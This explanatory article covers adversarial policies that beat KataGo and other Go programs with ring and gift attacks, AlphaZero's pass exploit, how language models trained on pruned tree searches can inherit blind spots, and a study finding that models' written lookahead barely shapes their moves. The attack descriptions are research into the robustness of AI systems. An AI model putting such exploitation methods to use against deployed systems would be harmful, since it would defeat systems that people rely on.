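The usual rule for recognizing false eyes can fail when a group forms a ring. Stones that look separate next to an eye may connect around the far side of the ring, so two eyes that look false can keep the group alive. People also find this confusing at first but usually understand it after a few examples. Wu thinks the network applies patterns from ordinary groups because rings are too rare in self-play for it to learn the exceptions.

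Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary plays too badly to win many games without exploiting the weakness, and its search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponents.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert in the group, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked program on an online server, and he beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. *Vision transformer*, another of the group's web pages, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as programs that also lose to such attacks. A bug in KataGo or one badly chosen search budget is unlikely to explain failures in so many programs.

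### A wrong value behind a low prior

A low prior and a false value can also occur together. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an exploiter against their own version of AlphaZero. In Go, their AlphaZero beat two older programs in every game, even when it used only its policy network. The exploiter still learned to beat it at every search budget they tested, but took longer to find the weakness at larger budgets.

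The exploiter kept playing until the board was almost full. Both players then passed, ending the game, and the exploiter won under the computer rules. AlphaZero had predicted until the end that it would win. Human players would have removed the exploiter's stones that could not avoid capture and given AlphaZero the win, so the weakness concerned scoring more than ordinary play.

AlphaZero's network gave passing a very low prior, so its search did not try a pass until the end of the game. The value network then rated the position after the pass at 1.0, a certain win. The search ran so many simulations of the pass that AlphaZero passed even when further search had corrected the estimate. In one case the value fell to 0.23, but the pass still had the most simulations.

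The low prior kept the search from testing the false value while AlphaZero could still have played differently. Timbers and colleagues guessed that the network had met such boards only at the start of its self-play training and had since forgotten that passing there loses.

In chess, their exploiter beat a version of AlphaZero from early in training but no version trained for at least twice as long. They suspected that it never won against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that those versions had no comparable weakness.

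### Adding the dangerous positions to KataGo's training

From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-written positions with rings. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent as players found more examples. The new networks defended well against the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues and the earlier team showed that retrained adversaries could still beat them:

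| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

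In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo makes a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back. But the recapture would recreate an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids, and a group of the adversary's stones that should have died survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko.

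In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, the group's post about this work, one reader suggested that the gift attack might exploit a horizon problem. Wu disagreed because the punishment comes within two or three moves and both the policy and the value network miss it. The same shape is common and harmless in ordinary games, and the network's predictions did not change when he switched to a different superko rule. He concluded that the network had probably generalised too far from the harmless cases. Because the sequence is so short, a longer search corrects this mistake more easily than a misread ring.

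In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, down from a win rate of 91 per cent. The ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary with the larger ring, using less than a tenth of the computation that went into training KataGo.

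The added positions taught KataGo to handle those attacks, but not attacks using rings that people would consider nearly the same. Wu notes that rings can vary in size, eyes, liberties and whether the group inside is alive, and that these features combine in an enormous number of ways. An adversary needs to find only one combination that the training missed.

### Repeated attacks and a different network

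Tseng and colleagues also tested whether alternating attack and defence would eventually eliminate KataGo's weaknesses. They started with the June 2022 KataGo network and the original ring adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

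Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the previous adversary in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits. Yet the final adversary won 42 per cent of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary, which had never faced the intermediate versions, won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Training against adversaries therefore gave KataGo partial protection, mostly when it could search for longer.

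The nine attack rounds, which searched for new weaknesses, took about 18 times as much computation as the nine defence rounds, which corrected known ones. The final KataGo had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 per cent of its games against the network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images. If convolution caused the weakness, a transformer should avoid it. The researchers trained the transformer entirely on its own self-play games, so it could not have copied the error from KataGo's games. They estimated that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits.

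The transformer still lost 2.5 per cent of its games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. After further training against the transformer, an adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11x11 board, where information travels a shorter distance. The weakness therefore does not depend on convolution, although a much deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues also cite a test of a network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks, like the one Ju and colleagues used for ladders. It resisted more ring attacks than a convolutional network of similar size, but not all of them.

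The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training. As the network became stronger at ordinary Go, it lost more often to the original adversary, and a small convolutional network trained for comparison showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that continued self-play does not reliably remove a blind spot. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same habits gives a program little reason to explore positions that both misjudge. They suggest training a program against a varied group of opponents as a next step, but they did not test their explanation this way.

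### KataGo in 2026

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because the remaining failures depend on rare combinations that nobody can list in advance.

According to KataGo's training site, the main run received its first transformer networks in August 2026 and began switching its self-play to them. By September they were stronger than the earlier networks, but the developers thought training problems were still holding them back. The site lists no results against ring attacks. The vision transformer's losses give little reason to expect the new design alone to fix the weakness, but that network was trained with only about 1 per cent as much computation as KataGo's May 2024 network, so its results may not predict how the new networks would do.

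## Language models trained on the results of tree search

KataGo's blind spots persist when its network gives the right move a very low prior or misjudges the position that follows. A tree search run by a language model can fail in the same two ways, because the model proposes the steps and often scores them too. Researchers use such searches to produce data that trains a model to solve similar problems in a single attempt. Some of these methods explicitly train the model to avoid steps that the search discarded, including good steps discarded by mistake.

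### How Tree of Thoughts works

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In chain-of-thought prompting, it writes out intermediate steps before its answer, but follows a single line of reasoning and does not compare alternatives. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) added a search over these steps.

One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Every solution takes three steps, because each step replaces two numbers with one. The search runs as follows:

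1. The model receives the remaining numbers and proposes next steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. A second prompt asks the model whether the numbers left can still make 24. It tries a few quick combinations, considers whether the numbers are too big or too small, and answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collects three such verdicts for each step.
3. The program keeps the five candidates with the best scores and prunes the rest.
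4. The search continues from those five until the puzzle is finished.

The tree reaches the end of the puzzle, so its depth is not truncated, but the search is limited in other ways. The model proposes only some of the possible steps, the program keeps only five candidates, and the scorer's lookahead consists of a few quick trials.

An ordinary program could try every sequence of steps, since four numbers allow at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888. Most language tasks have far too many possible next steps to list. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, compares the proposal stage to partial expansion, an older technique in which a search generates only some of the successors. Sharon also warns that a model asked to list several options tends to produce only a few highly probable ones. Asking again can produce different options, so a step missing from one search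 may appear in another.

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 relatively hard puzzles in May 2023. With a single chain of thought, it solved 4 per cent, and about 60 per cent of the single chains failed at the first step. With Tree of Thoughts, it solved 74 per cent, or 45 per cent when the search kept only one candidate per step. Sampling 100 separate chains per puzzle generated slightly more text than the search but produced at least one correct answer for only 49 per cent of the puzzles.

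### A solution that looks hopeless

For 3, 3, 8 and 8, the only solution is 8 / (3 − 8/3). The first step divides 8 by 3, which leaves 8/3, 3 and 8. The second subtracts 8/3 from 3, which leaves 1/3 and 8. Dividing 8 by 1/3 then gives 24.

After the first step, a few quick trials fail to make 24 from the three remaining numbers. Adding them gives about 13.67, 8/3 × 3 + 8 gives 16, and 8/3 × 8 + 3 gives about 24.33. Multiplying 3 by 8 gives 24 but leaves 8/3 unused. A scorer that tried only these combinations could easily label the position impossible.

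With a simpler scorer, we can calculate exactly what the search would prune. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used a rule for a similar number game that prefers positions where the sum of the remaining numbers is close to the target. Leaving aside negative results, the puzzle has 13 different first steps. These are the eight that the rule ranks highest:

| First step | Numbers left | Sum | Distance from 24 | Among the best five? |
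|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 = 9 | 8, 8, 9 | 25 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 + 3 = 6 | 6, 8, 8 | 22 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 + 8 = 11 | 3, 8, 11 | 22 | 2 | Yes |
| 8 + 8 = 16 | 3, 3, 16 | 22 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 / 3 = 1 | 1, 8, 8 | 17 | 7 | Yes |
| 3 − 3 = 0 | 0, 8, 8 | 16 | 8 | No |
| 8 − 3 = 5 | 3, 5, 8 | 16 | 8 | No |
| 8 / 3 | 8/3, 3, 8 | 13.67 | 10.33 | No |

The search keeps five dead ends and prunes the only step that can lead to 24. Keeping eight candidates would preserve that step for one more round, but the next correct step leaves 1/3 and 8, whose sum is even further from 24.

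As with the material count in the trapped-queen example, the decisive operation comes after the program scores the position. The error is also systematic, because the rule undervalues any solution that ends by dividing by a small fraction.

A language model might never propose the step 8/3. *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (2024) includes a Game of 24 prompt similar to the one for Tree of Thoughts. The prompt asks for at least six next steps, and its sample steps, such as 8 / 2 = 4, all produce whole numbers. A model that followed this pattern would leave out 8/3, and even a perfect scorer could not restore it.

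### Wrong scores and missing proposals

Yao and colleagues found that tree search sometimes wrongly pruned grids when solving 20 five-by-five crosswords. The search filled in one word at a time and abandoned a grid if GPT-4 judged any remaining clue impossible to fill. GPT-4 sometimes rejected words in a grid that was already correct. For example, it mistook "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling.

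Pruning still helped overall. Without it, the share of correct words fell from 60 to 41.5 per cent. But the search without pruning reached the full solution to four crosswords, three of which the search with pruning had failed to solve within its limit of 100 steps. The sample is small, but pruning probably excluded the solution in those three puzzles.

In the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues also varied which model proposed the steps and which one scored them:

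| Proposes steps | Scores steps | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

Replacing the scorer with a weaker model lowered performance by 10 percentage points, while replacing the proposer lowered it by 43. In this game, missing proposals therefore hurt performance more than wrong scores did. If the same holds for other tasks, a student's gaps will come more often from steps the search never tried than from steps it tried and pruned.

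### Turning pruned steps into training data

*Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained models on the choices made during a Tree of Thoughts search. At each point in the search, the model generates 10 possible next steps. It then rates how likely each step is to help answer the question, with 10 points for "likely" and 1 for "impossible". The program averages several ratings of each step and keeps the best five steps. The search ends when a step contains a final answer.

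Each step on the selected path then becomes a preferred example, and all other steps proposed from the same point become dispreferred ones, including steps that survived the pruning but did not end up on the path. About 200 questions produce some 6,500 pairs. The method does not use known correct answers, so the selected path may be wrong.

For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ( β · [ log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l)) ] )

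where w is the preferred step and l the dispreferred one. The model in training gives a step the probability π, and the original model gave it π₀. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1. This loss comes from direct preference optimization, a method that developers often use to train models on human preferences.

Suppose the search on 3, 3, 8 and 8 proposes 8/3 but selects a path that begins with 3 × 3 = 9. That path cannot reach 24, but without an answer check, its first step is still marked as preferred over 8/3. Before training, the loss for this pair is log 2, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of 3 × 3 = 9 and cuts that of 8/3 to a fifth, the loss falls to about 0.585, and the student has learned to avoid the only correct first step. If the search had never proposed 8/3, that step would not appear in any pair, and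 training would affect it only indirectly.

Zhang, Du and colleagues used seven datasets of questions, factual claims to verify and arithmetic word problems, but not the Game of 24. The table gives average accuracy, rounded to whole percentages. All the student models answer with a single chain of thought.

| Model | Untrained, single chain | Tree search (teacher) | Student trained on selected paths | Student trained on preferences |
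|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 36% | 39% | 38% | 41% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 41% | 46% | 43% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 48% | 46% | 49% |

The students trained on preferences roughly matched the tree search and answered more than 50 times faster. The preference pairs were therefore useful overall, even if some were wrong. But average accuracy does not show whether the students inherited their remaining mistakes from the search.

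The researchers tested variants of the method with the smaller LLaMA2 model on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require combining two facts. Accuracy rose steadily as they included more dispreferred steps. It made little difference whether these were only the lowest-scoring alternatives, all that scored below the preferred step, or all that were not on the selected path. This comparison cannot rule out harm from wrong pruning, because a good step with a wrongly low score can count as dispreferred in all three versions.

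Comparing whole paths instead of single steps lowered relative accuracy by 4.6 per cent and did worse than training on the selected paths alone. If two paths begin with the same steps, their effects on training cancel out, so the student learns only from the part where the paths differ.

Repeating the whole procedure had mixed results. Over two rounds, the model's accuracy with a single chain rose from 29.6 to 33.6 per cent. Tree search accuracy with the same model rose from 33.6 to 34.4 per cent in the first round, then fell back to 33.6 in the second. In a separate run that began by training on selected paths, tree search accuracy dropped from 33.6 to 30.4 per cent after one round.

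Zhang, Du and colleagues suspect that the trained model proposes less varied steps, leaving the next search fewer to choose from. If so, a wrongly rejected step also becomes harder to rediscover, much like a move with a low prior in AlphaZero. However, the drop to 30.4 per cent is a difference of only four questions.

In one example, the student did not repeat its teacher's mistake. The question was when the author of "Annabel Lee" joined the army. The tree search selected a path with the date August 16, 1827, but the trained student gave the correct date, May 27. The untrained model had also produced the correct date in its reasoning, but then answered with the date of Edgar Allan Poe's death. The student may therefore have kept knowledge it had before training.

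### Training only on successful paths

If the correct answers are known, researchers can discard paths that end in a wrong answer. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to mathematics and science questions. A variant of MCTS searches for solutions, and the policy trains only on complete paths with correct final answers. The next search then uses the improved policy.

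In the 3, 3, 8, 8 puzzle, the answer check would reject the path from 3 × 3 = 9, so the student would not learn that this is a good start. But if the search has pruned 8/3, it finds no solution, and the puzzle contributes no training example. The training data then includes puzzles with whole-number solutions but none that require fractions, so the teacher's pruning leaves a gap even though every remaining answer is correct.

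A correct answer also doesn't prove that every step was sound. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues note that language models often reach the right answer by chance after wrong or useless steps. They therefore train a process reward model, which scores partial solutions, on values calculated from the search tree. A step counts as correct if the tree contains a correct answer that follows from it. The value after step k is

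v(k) = max( v(k−1) ± (1 − v(k−1)) / (m + 1), 0 )

with a plus sign for a correct step and a minus sign for a wrong one. The value starts at 0. For a correct step, m is the number of steps still needed to reach the answer. In a Game of 24 solution, m is 2, 1 and then 0, so the values rise from 1/3 to 2/3 to 1. A wrong first step has a value of 0.

These labels can also be wrong when the search is incomplete. The solution for 4, 9, 10 and 13 can begin with either 13 − 9 = 4 or 10 − 4 = 6. Suppose the search finds the solution after starting with 13 − 9 = 4, but every path it completes after starting with 10 − 4 = 6 ends in a wrong total. The process reward model then learns a value of 0 for 10 − 4 = 6, although the correct value is 1/3. Saha and colleagues' robot planner has the same weakness, because its value targets also depend on which successes the search happens to find.

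A later round can correct the label if its search finds the missing continuation. But the updated process reward model guides that search, and the low score it gives the step makes the search less likely to explore that step. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues reported that their models kept improving over several rounds, so such errors did not stop overall progress.

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also used MCTS to train small language models, but checked each step by running Python code included in it. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, four rounds of training raised a 7-billion-parameter model to 90.0 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. The training started from 747,000 problems.

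Running code catches errors in calculation but not errors in planning. The code for 3 × 3 = 9 runs correctly, even though the step makes the puzzle unsolvable. The code for 8/3 also runs correctly, but the search can still prune that step because it looks unpromising.

### Training on whole searches

Gandhi and colleagues instead trained a student on the complete record of each search, including its dead ends. Their task was Countdown, which resembles the Game of 24 but has a different target number each time.

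*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example of such a record, in which the search must make 10 from the numbers 2, 3 and 5. It first tries 2 × 5 = 10, but it must also use the 3, and adding or subtracting it gives 13 or 7. It then goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 or 1 with the remaining 5. Finally, it tries 2 + 3 = 5 and adds the other 5 to make 10. If a student were trained only on the solution, its training data would include just the last two calculations.

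Gandhi and colleagues generated training data by running 12 simple search strategies on problems with four numbers. The strategies differed in the order in which they explored positions, how they scored them and how many they kept. Of the 500,000 searches, 57 per cent found a solution. A transformer trained on records of all the searches solved 51.3 per cent of problems with new sets of numbers, compared with 25.7 per cent for the same kind of network trained on a correct solution to every training problem.

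The student learns from records of the teacher's searches to abandon a failed attempt and try another, which helps it recover from its own bad choices. But the records contain no examples of the teacher pursuing a step that it always prunes, so the student can find such a step only by departing from the searches it learned from.

Gandhi and colleagues encouraged this with further training. In one version, the student generated its own searches and trained on the successful ones. In another, it was rewarded for reaching the target and for keeping its search short. These methods raised accuracy by about 5 and 6 percentage points. The resulting models also solved some problems that none of the 12 strategies they had learned from could solve, though only about 4 per cent of the 10,000 tested.

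*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a more direct repair. The method replaces one of the positions explored in a student's search with the next position from a known solution, deletes the rest of the search, and has the student continue from there. If the student again misses the next correct step, the method inserts that one too. For the 3, 3, 8, 8 puzzle, this would put 8/3 back into the training text, but someone must know the solution in advance.

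*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer trained to write out minimax searches in chess. The network had already learned to estimate the value of each legal move. Stockfish scored the positions in the search examples. The written trees contained two to five moves per position and extended up to three levels beyond the initial estimates.

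The student played better when the prompt asked for a larger tree. In one position, its initial estimates favoured a move to d6, but after looking one level further at its top three moves, it found that another of them, a capture on g6, was the only winning move. This search can correct the order of the top moves, but it would miss a winning move initially ranked below them.

The student also sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions because the search examples it trained on did not include the quickest wins. Schultz and colleagues therefore stopped the test games once either side was ahead by the equivalent of 12 pawns. The fault came from missing information in the training targets, not from a short search, as did a similar fault in Ruoss and colleagues' chess network. A student that writes out a search may also fail to base its move on that search, and researchers have tested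 for this with a four-in-a-row game.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried MCTS while developing its R1 reasoning model and reported in 2025 that it had not worked. BestHub's *DeepSeek vs MCTS*, a secondary account, gives two reasons. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the length of the text, and a value model reliable enough to guide the search is hard to build. DeepSeek had limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, but found that this could trap the model in a local optimum, an answer that is better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall.

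These difficulties match the two weaknesses of Tree of Thoughts. A limit on continuations can exclude a good step, and an unreliable value model can reject one. Guan and colleagues succeeded with a similar loop, possibly because they worked only on mathematics, where code can verify many steps.

DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning on complete answers, rewarding the model when the final answer was correct. This training has no tree to prune, but the model can learn only from solutions it happens to produce. BestHub notes that this kind of training often misses important lines of reasoning. *DeepSearch* (2025) tries to reduce this problem by adding MCTS to the training. The model then also learns from the steps that the search explores, so what it learns again depends on how the search selects those steps.

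### Whether students repeat their teachers' failures

None of these studies measured whether the student later avoids the good steps that its search wrongly pruned. Gandhi and colleagues came closest by calculating how strongly the student's successes and failures on individual problems correlated with those of each search strategy, and how many positions the student and each strategy both visited.

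The overlap in positions ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, where 1 means identical searches. It was highest for a depth-first strategy using the sum rule and lowest for a breadth-first strategy using the same rule and keeping five positions. Correlations between successes showed a similar pattern, so the student did not simply copy one teacher. But even a high correlation would not prove inheritance, because some problems are hard for any search.

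The student was also tested on 10,000 training problems that the recorded search had failed to solve, so it had learned from an unsuccessful attempt at each. After the further training, it solved about 36 per cent of them, which shows that it did not always inherit the teacher's failures.

The same models solved about 57 per cent of problems with new numbers. Inherited errors could explain part of that gap, but problems that one search fails to solve are probably harder than average. Training a second student on successful searches of those 10,000 problems would not separate the two explanations, because that student would see the answers. A fairer comparison would exclude the problems from one student's training and then test both students on them.

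## Do language models act on the lookahead they write out?

When a language model reasons about a game, it often writes out lookahead consisting of a candidate move, the opponent's likely reply, and its own answer to that reply. But it may not use this lookahead to choose its move. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Akcali and colleagues (2026) compared what models wrote with what they played, and concluded that the models' choices were largely unaffected by anything beyond the first move.

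Twenty-seven models played four-in-a-row on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns. The first player to line up four pieces wins, and unlike in Connect Four, a player can take any empty square. Each model played four games against every other, for 1,404 games in all. The analysis excludes 13 models whose full reasoning was not available, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The remaining 14 were four DeepSeek models, three from Qwen, two each from GLM and Kimi, Llama-3.3-70B, and GPT-OSS-120B at two levels of reasoning effort. They produced 9,696 reasoning traces, one for each turn.

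### From reasoning traces to search trees

GPT-5 read each trace and listed every move the player had explicitly considered. These moves form a tree, with candidate moves for the current turn at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, and so on. For example, if a player considers one square and two possible replies to it, then considers a second square without looking further, the tree has a breadth of 2 (the two candidate moves) and a maximum depth of 2.

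A program that collects every square named in the text would overcount the moves a model considered, because models also name squares when they describe the board. Chen and colleagues tried one, and it found 18.1 squares per trace, while a human reader found 6.3 considered moves.

GPT-5's trees were checked against 140 traces that a person had transcribed by hand. GPT-5 got the maximum depth right in 98.6 per cent of them and the entire tree right in 75 per cent. The wrong trees had a median difference of one move. The share of moves GPT-5 found fell from 97 per cent at depth 1 to 84 per cent at depth 4. But it added about as many wrong moves as it missed, so it did not make the trees look systematically shallower than they were.

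### Four rules for choosing a move

Chen and colleagues then tested which of four rules best predicted each model's moves. All four use an evaluation function h, which counts pairs, threes and fours in a row for each side and measures how close the pieces are to the centre. The researchers fitted the feature weights separately for each model.

The discounted rule gives each position s in the tree the value

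V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · V(s′)

where s′ is the next position with the highest value if the player is to move, or the lowest if the opponent is. If the trace goes no further than s, its value is simply h(s). The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the deeper positions count. With γ at 1, this becomes the full-tree rule, which is ordinary minimax over the moves in the trace. With γ at 0, it becomes the myopic rule, which scores only the position right after each candidate move. The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores every legal move in the same way as the myopic rule.

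In this invented example, the trace considers moves A and B, with two replies to each, but never mentions C:

| Move | Score right after the move | Scores after the two replies | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 and −4 | −4 |
| B | 1 | 2 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | Not in the trace | None |

The myopic rule ranks A highest, the full-tree rule ranks B highest because the opponent has a strong reply to A, and the no-tree rule ranks C highest. The discounted rule switches from A to B when γ rises above about 0.31. Each rule gives each move a probability proportional to e^V, where V is the move's value under that rule, so the myopic rule gives A 88 per cent and the full-tree rule gives B 99 per cent.

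### The myopic rule predicted the moves best

Llama-3.3-70B produced too few usable trees, which left 13 models. The myopic rule predicted the moves of all 13 better than the full-tree rule did. Only the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree rule was right on 512. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. The full-tree rule did worse relative to the myopic rule for models with deeper trees.

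The traces still mattered, because the rules that used them beat the no-tree rule. Knowing which moves a model had considered helped most when it had considered only a few. In the example, a model that never considers C cannot play it, however good C looks.

To check the method, Chen and colleagues generated artificial moves from the full-tree and myopic rules and tested whether fitting could identify the rule behind them. It did for 12 of the 13 models, all except Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had only 211 usable turns.

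The evaluation function is a more serious concern because its features came from a study of human players. If those features describe deep positions badly, the full-tree rule will predict badly even for a model that does use its lookahead. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a more general function, which counts each side's pieces in every possible line of four. The myopic rule again fitted all 13 models better, although it predicted the exact move more often for only 12 of them.

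This time γ was zero for 10 models, 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. Chen and colleagues regard these values as small, but 0.44 is enough to change the choice from A to B in the example. Some models may therefore make limited use of their lookahead.

The comparison may also be unfair to the full-tree rule. A reply adds a piece for the opponent, so it usually lowers the position's score. Under the full-tree rule, a candidate with a written reply can therefore look worse than an equally good one without a written reply. If models explore the moves they are most likely to play more than others, the rule lowers the scores of those moves. Changing the features does not clearly solve this.

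### Depth in language models and in people

The models' average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78. Models with larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B also searched more and won more at high effort than at medium effort, although the extra reasoning could have helped in other ways, such as reading the board correctly.

Models that considered more candidate moves won more often, but greater depth made no detectable difference after controlling for breadth. This is weak evidence that depth does not help, because breadth and depth rose together and 14 data points are too few to separate their effects reliably.

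Chen and colleagues contrast the 1.78 plies with a depth of 4 to 6 for people playing the same game. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) estimated the human depth by fitting a search program to each person's moves, since they could not observe what participants were thinking. The program explores the most promising line first, drops weak branches and sometimes overlooks a pattern on the board. Planning depth is the length of the best line in the tree it builds. The fitted program also predicted how long people took to move and where they looked, which supports the idea that people search in a similar way.

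The exact depth is less certain. The estimate exceeded what players reported, and the program often kept searching after its choice had stopped changing. When van Opheusden and colleagues made the program stop earlier, the estimate fell. Counting moves in a written trace also differs from inferring depth from someone's choices, so the gap between 1.78 and 4 to 6 may overstate the real difference.

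The human study only partly supports Chen and colleagues' description of deeper search as the main driver of human skill. Thirty people gained about 90 Elo points over five practice sessions. By the fitted program's estimate, 36 of these points came from deeper planning and 46 from overlooking fewer patterns.

Beginners may also be a fairer comparison, because the language models did not practise between games. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* proposes that people facing an unfamiliar game simulate it quickly and shallowly. Its model of an expert, based on van Opheusden and colleagues' data, searches about five plies deep.

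### Deleting parts of the reasoning

In a second experiment, which did not rely on fitted rules, Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from a finished trace, gave the rest back to the model that wrote it, and checked whether it still chose the same move. The model had to answer at once, so it could not redo the missing analysis. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, had labelled each paragraph with the candidate move discussed and the depth of every simulated move. On 150 paragraphs labelled by hand, Claude found 98 per cent of the simulated moves.

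They tested three reasoning models. These are the results for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking:

| Edit to the trace | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove the final decision | 2.1% |
| Also remove the largest branch about a rejected move | 1.2% |
| Remove the final decision and the branch about the chosen move | 32.0% |
| Then restore paragraphs that mention only depth-1 moves | 4.1% |
| Then restore deeper paragraphs as well | 3.7% |

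The branch about the chosen move clearly influenced the decision. Restoring the depth-1 paragraphs recovered nearly all of that influence, and restoring deeper ones made almost no further difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that deep lookahead has a negligible causal effect on the choice.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. After analysing several replies, a model may write a paragraph saying that its candidate move "wins by force". The experiment restores this paragraph because it mentions only a depth-1 move, but the verdict in it may have come from the deeper analysis. The results show that the model does not need to reread its deeper lines once it has the verdict, but those lines could still have shaped the verdict. A stricter test would alter the deeper lines before the model writes its verdict and then let it continue.

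The model also chose the same move 68 per cent of the time when the entire branch was removed. In those cases the board and the remaining text were enough to produce that choice, so much of the written analysis may have been unnecessary.

### Possible causes of short-sighted choices

Even if the models do choose myopically, the study does not show that they inherited this from a search. None of them is known to have learned from truncated tree search. DeepSeek gave up on MCTS while developing R1, yet a version of R1 was among the 13 models whose moves the myopic rule predicted best. The models also wrote out deeper moves and then gave them little weight, whereas a model that had copied a two-ply search would more likely have stopped writing after two plies.

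One explanation, which Chen and colleagues suggest, is that the models cannot simulate the game reliably. If a model's predicted position at ply 4 is probably wrong, ignoring it may be sensible. Chess results support part of this argument. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) asked two much newer models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro, for a move and the line they expected after it. The researchers counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by at least 10 per cent.

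| Model | Sound first move, puzzles | Whole line sound, puzzles | Sound first move, ordinary positions | Whole line sound, ordinary positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 86.8% | 61.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% | 97.1% | 66.6% |

When the two general models started a line with a sound move, the line contained a later mistake about 20% of the time in puzzles and nearly 30% of the time in ordinary positions. The test does not show whether the models relied on these lines to choose a move or had already settled on one.

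Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, a small chess model, by connecting a language model to a Leela network. They trained it on explanations that combine its own analyses of the positions after three candidate moves, and its rating rose from 1782 to 2697. QUEEN chooses much better moves than GPT-5.6-Sol, but the lines it writes are only slightly more reliable. In a sample explanation, the best move appears before the line, so the written line cannot have produced that choice. The choice may come from the Leela network.

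Language models can write plans that are impossible to carry out. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning on tic-tac-toe. In one position, it planned a move on the assumption that the opponent would have to reply on an occupied square, so the plan cannot have been a working simulation of the game. The move still counted as optimal, but that is little evidence of skill. Judging by the number of pieces, it was O's turn and O would lose after playing on either free square, so either move would have counted as optimal.

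Training on human text is another possible cause. Game commentary often gives a line to justify a move a player has already made. A model trained on such text could learn to choose its move by recognising patterns and write lookahead as an explanation. Reinforcement learning on final answers would not necessarily correct this, because it rewards a good move whether or not the lookahead contributed to it. Both ideas are plausible, but Chen and colleagues' experiments do not test them.

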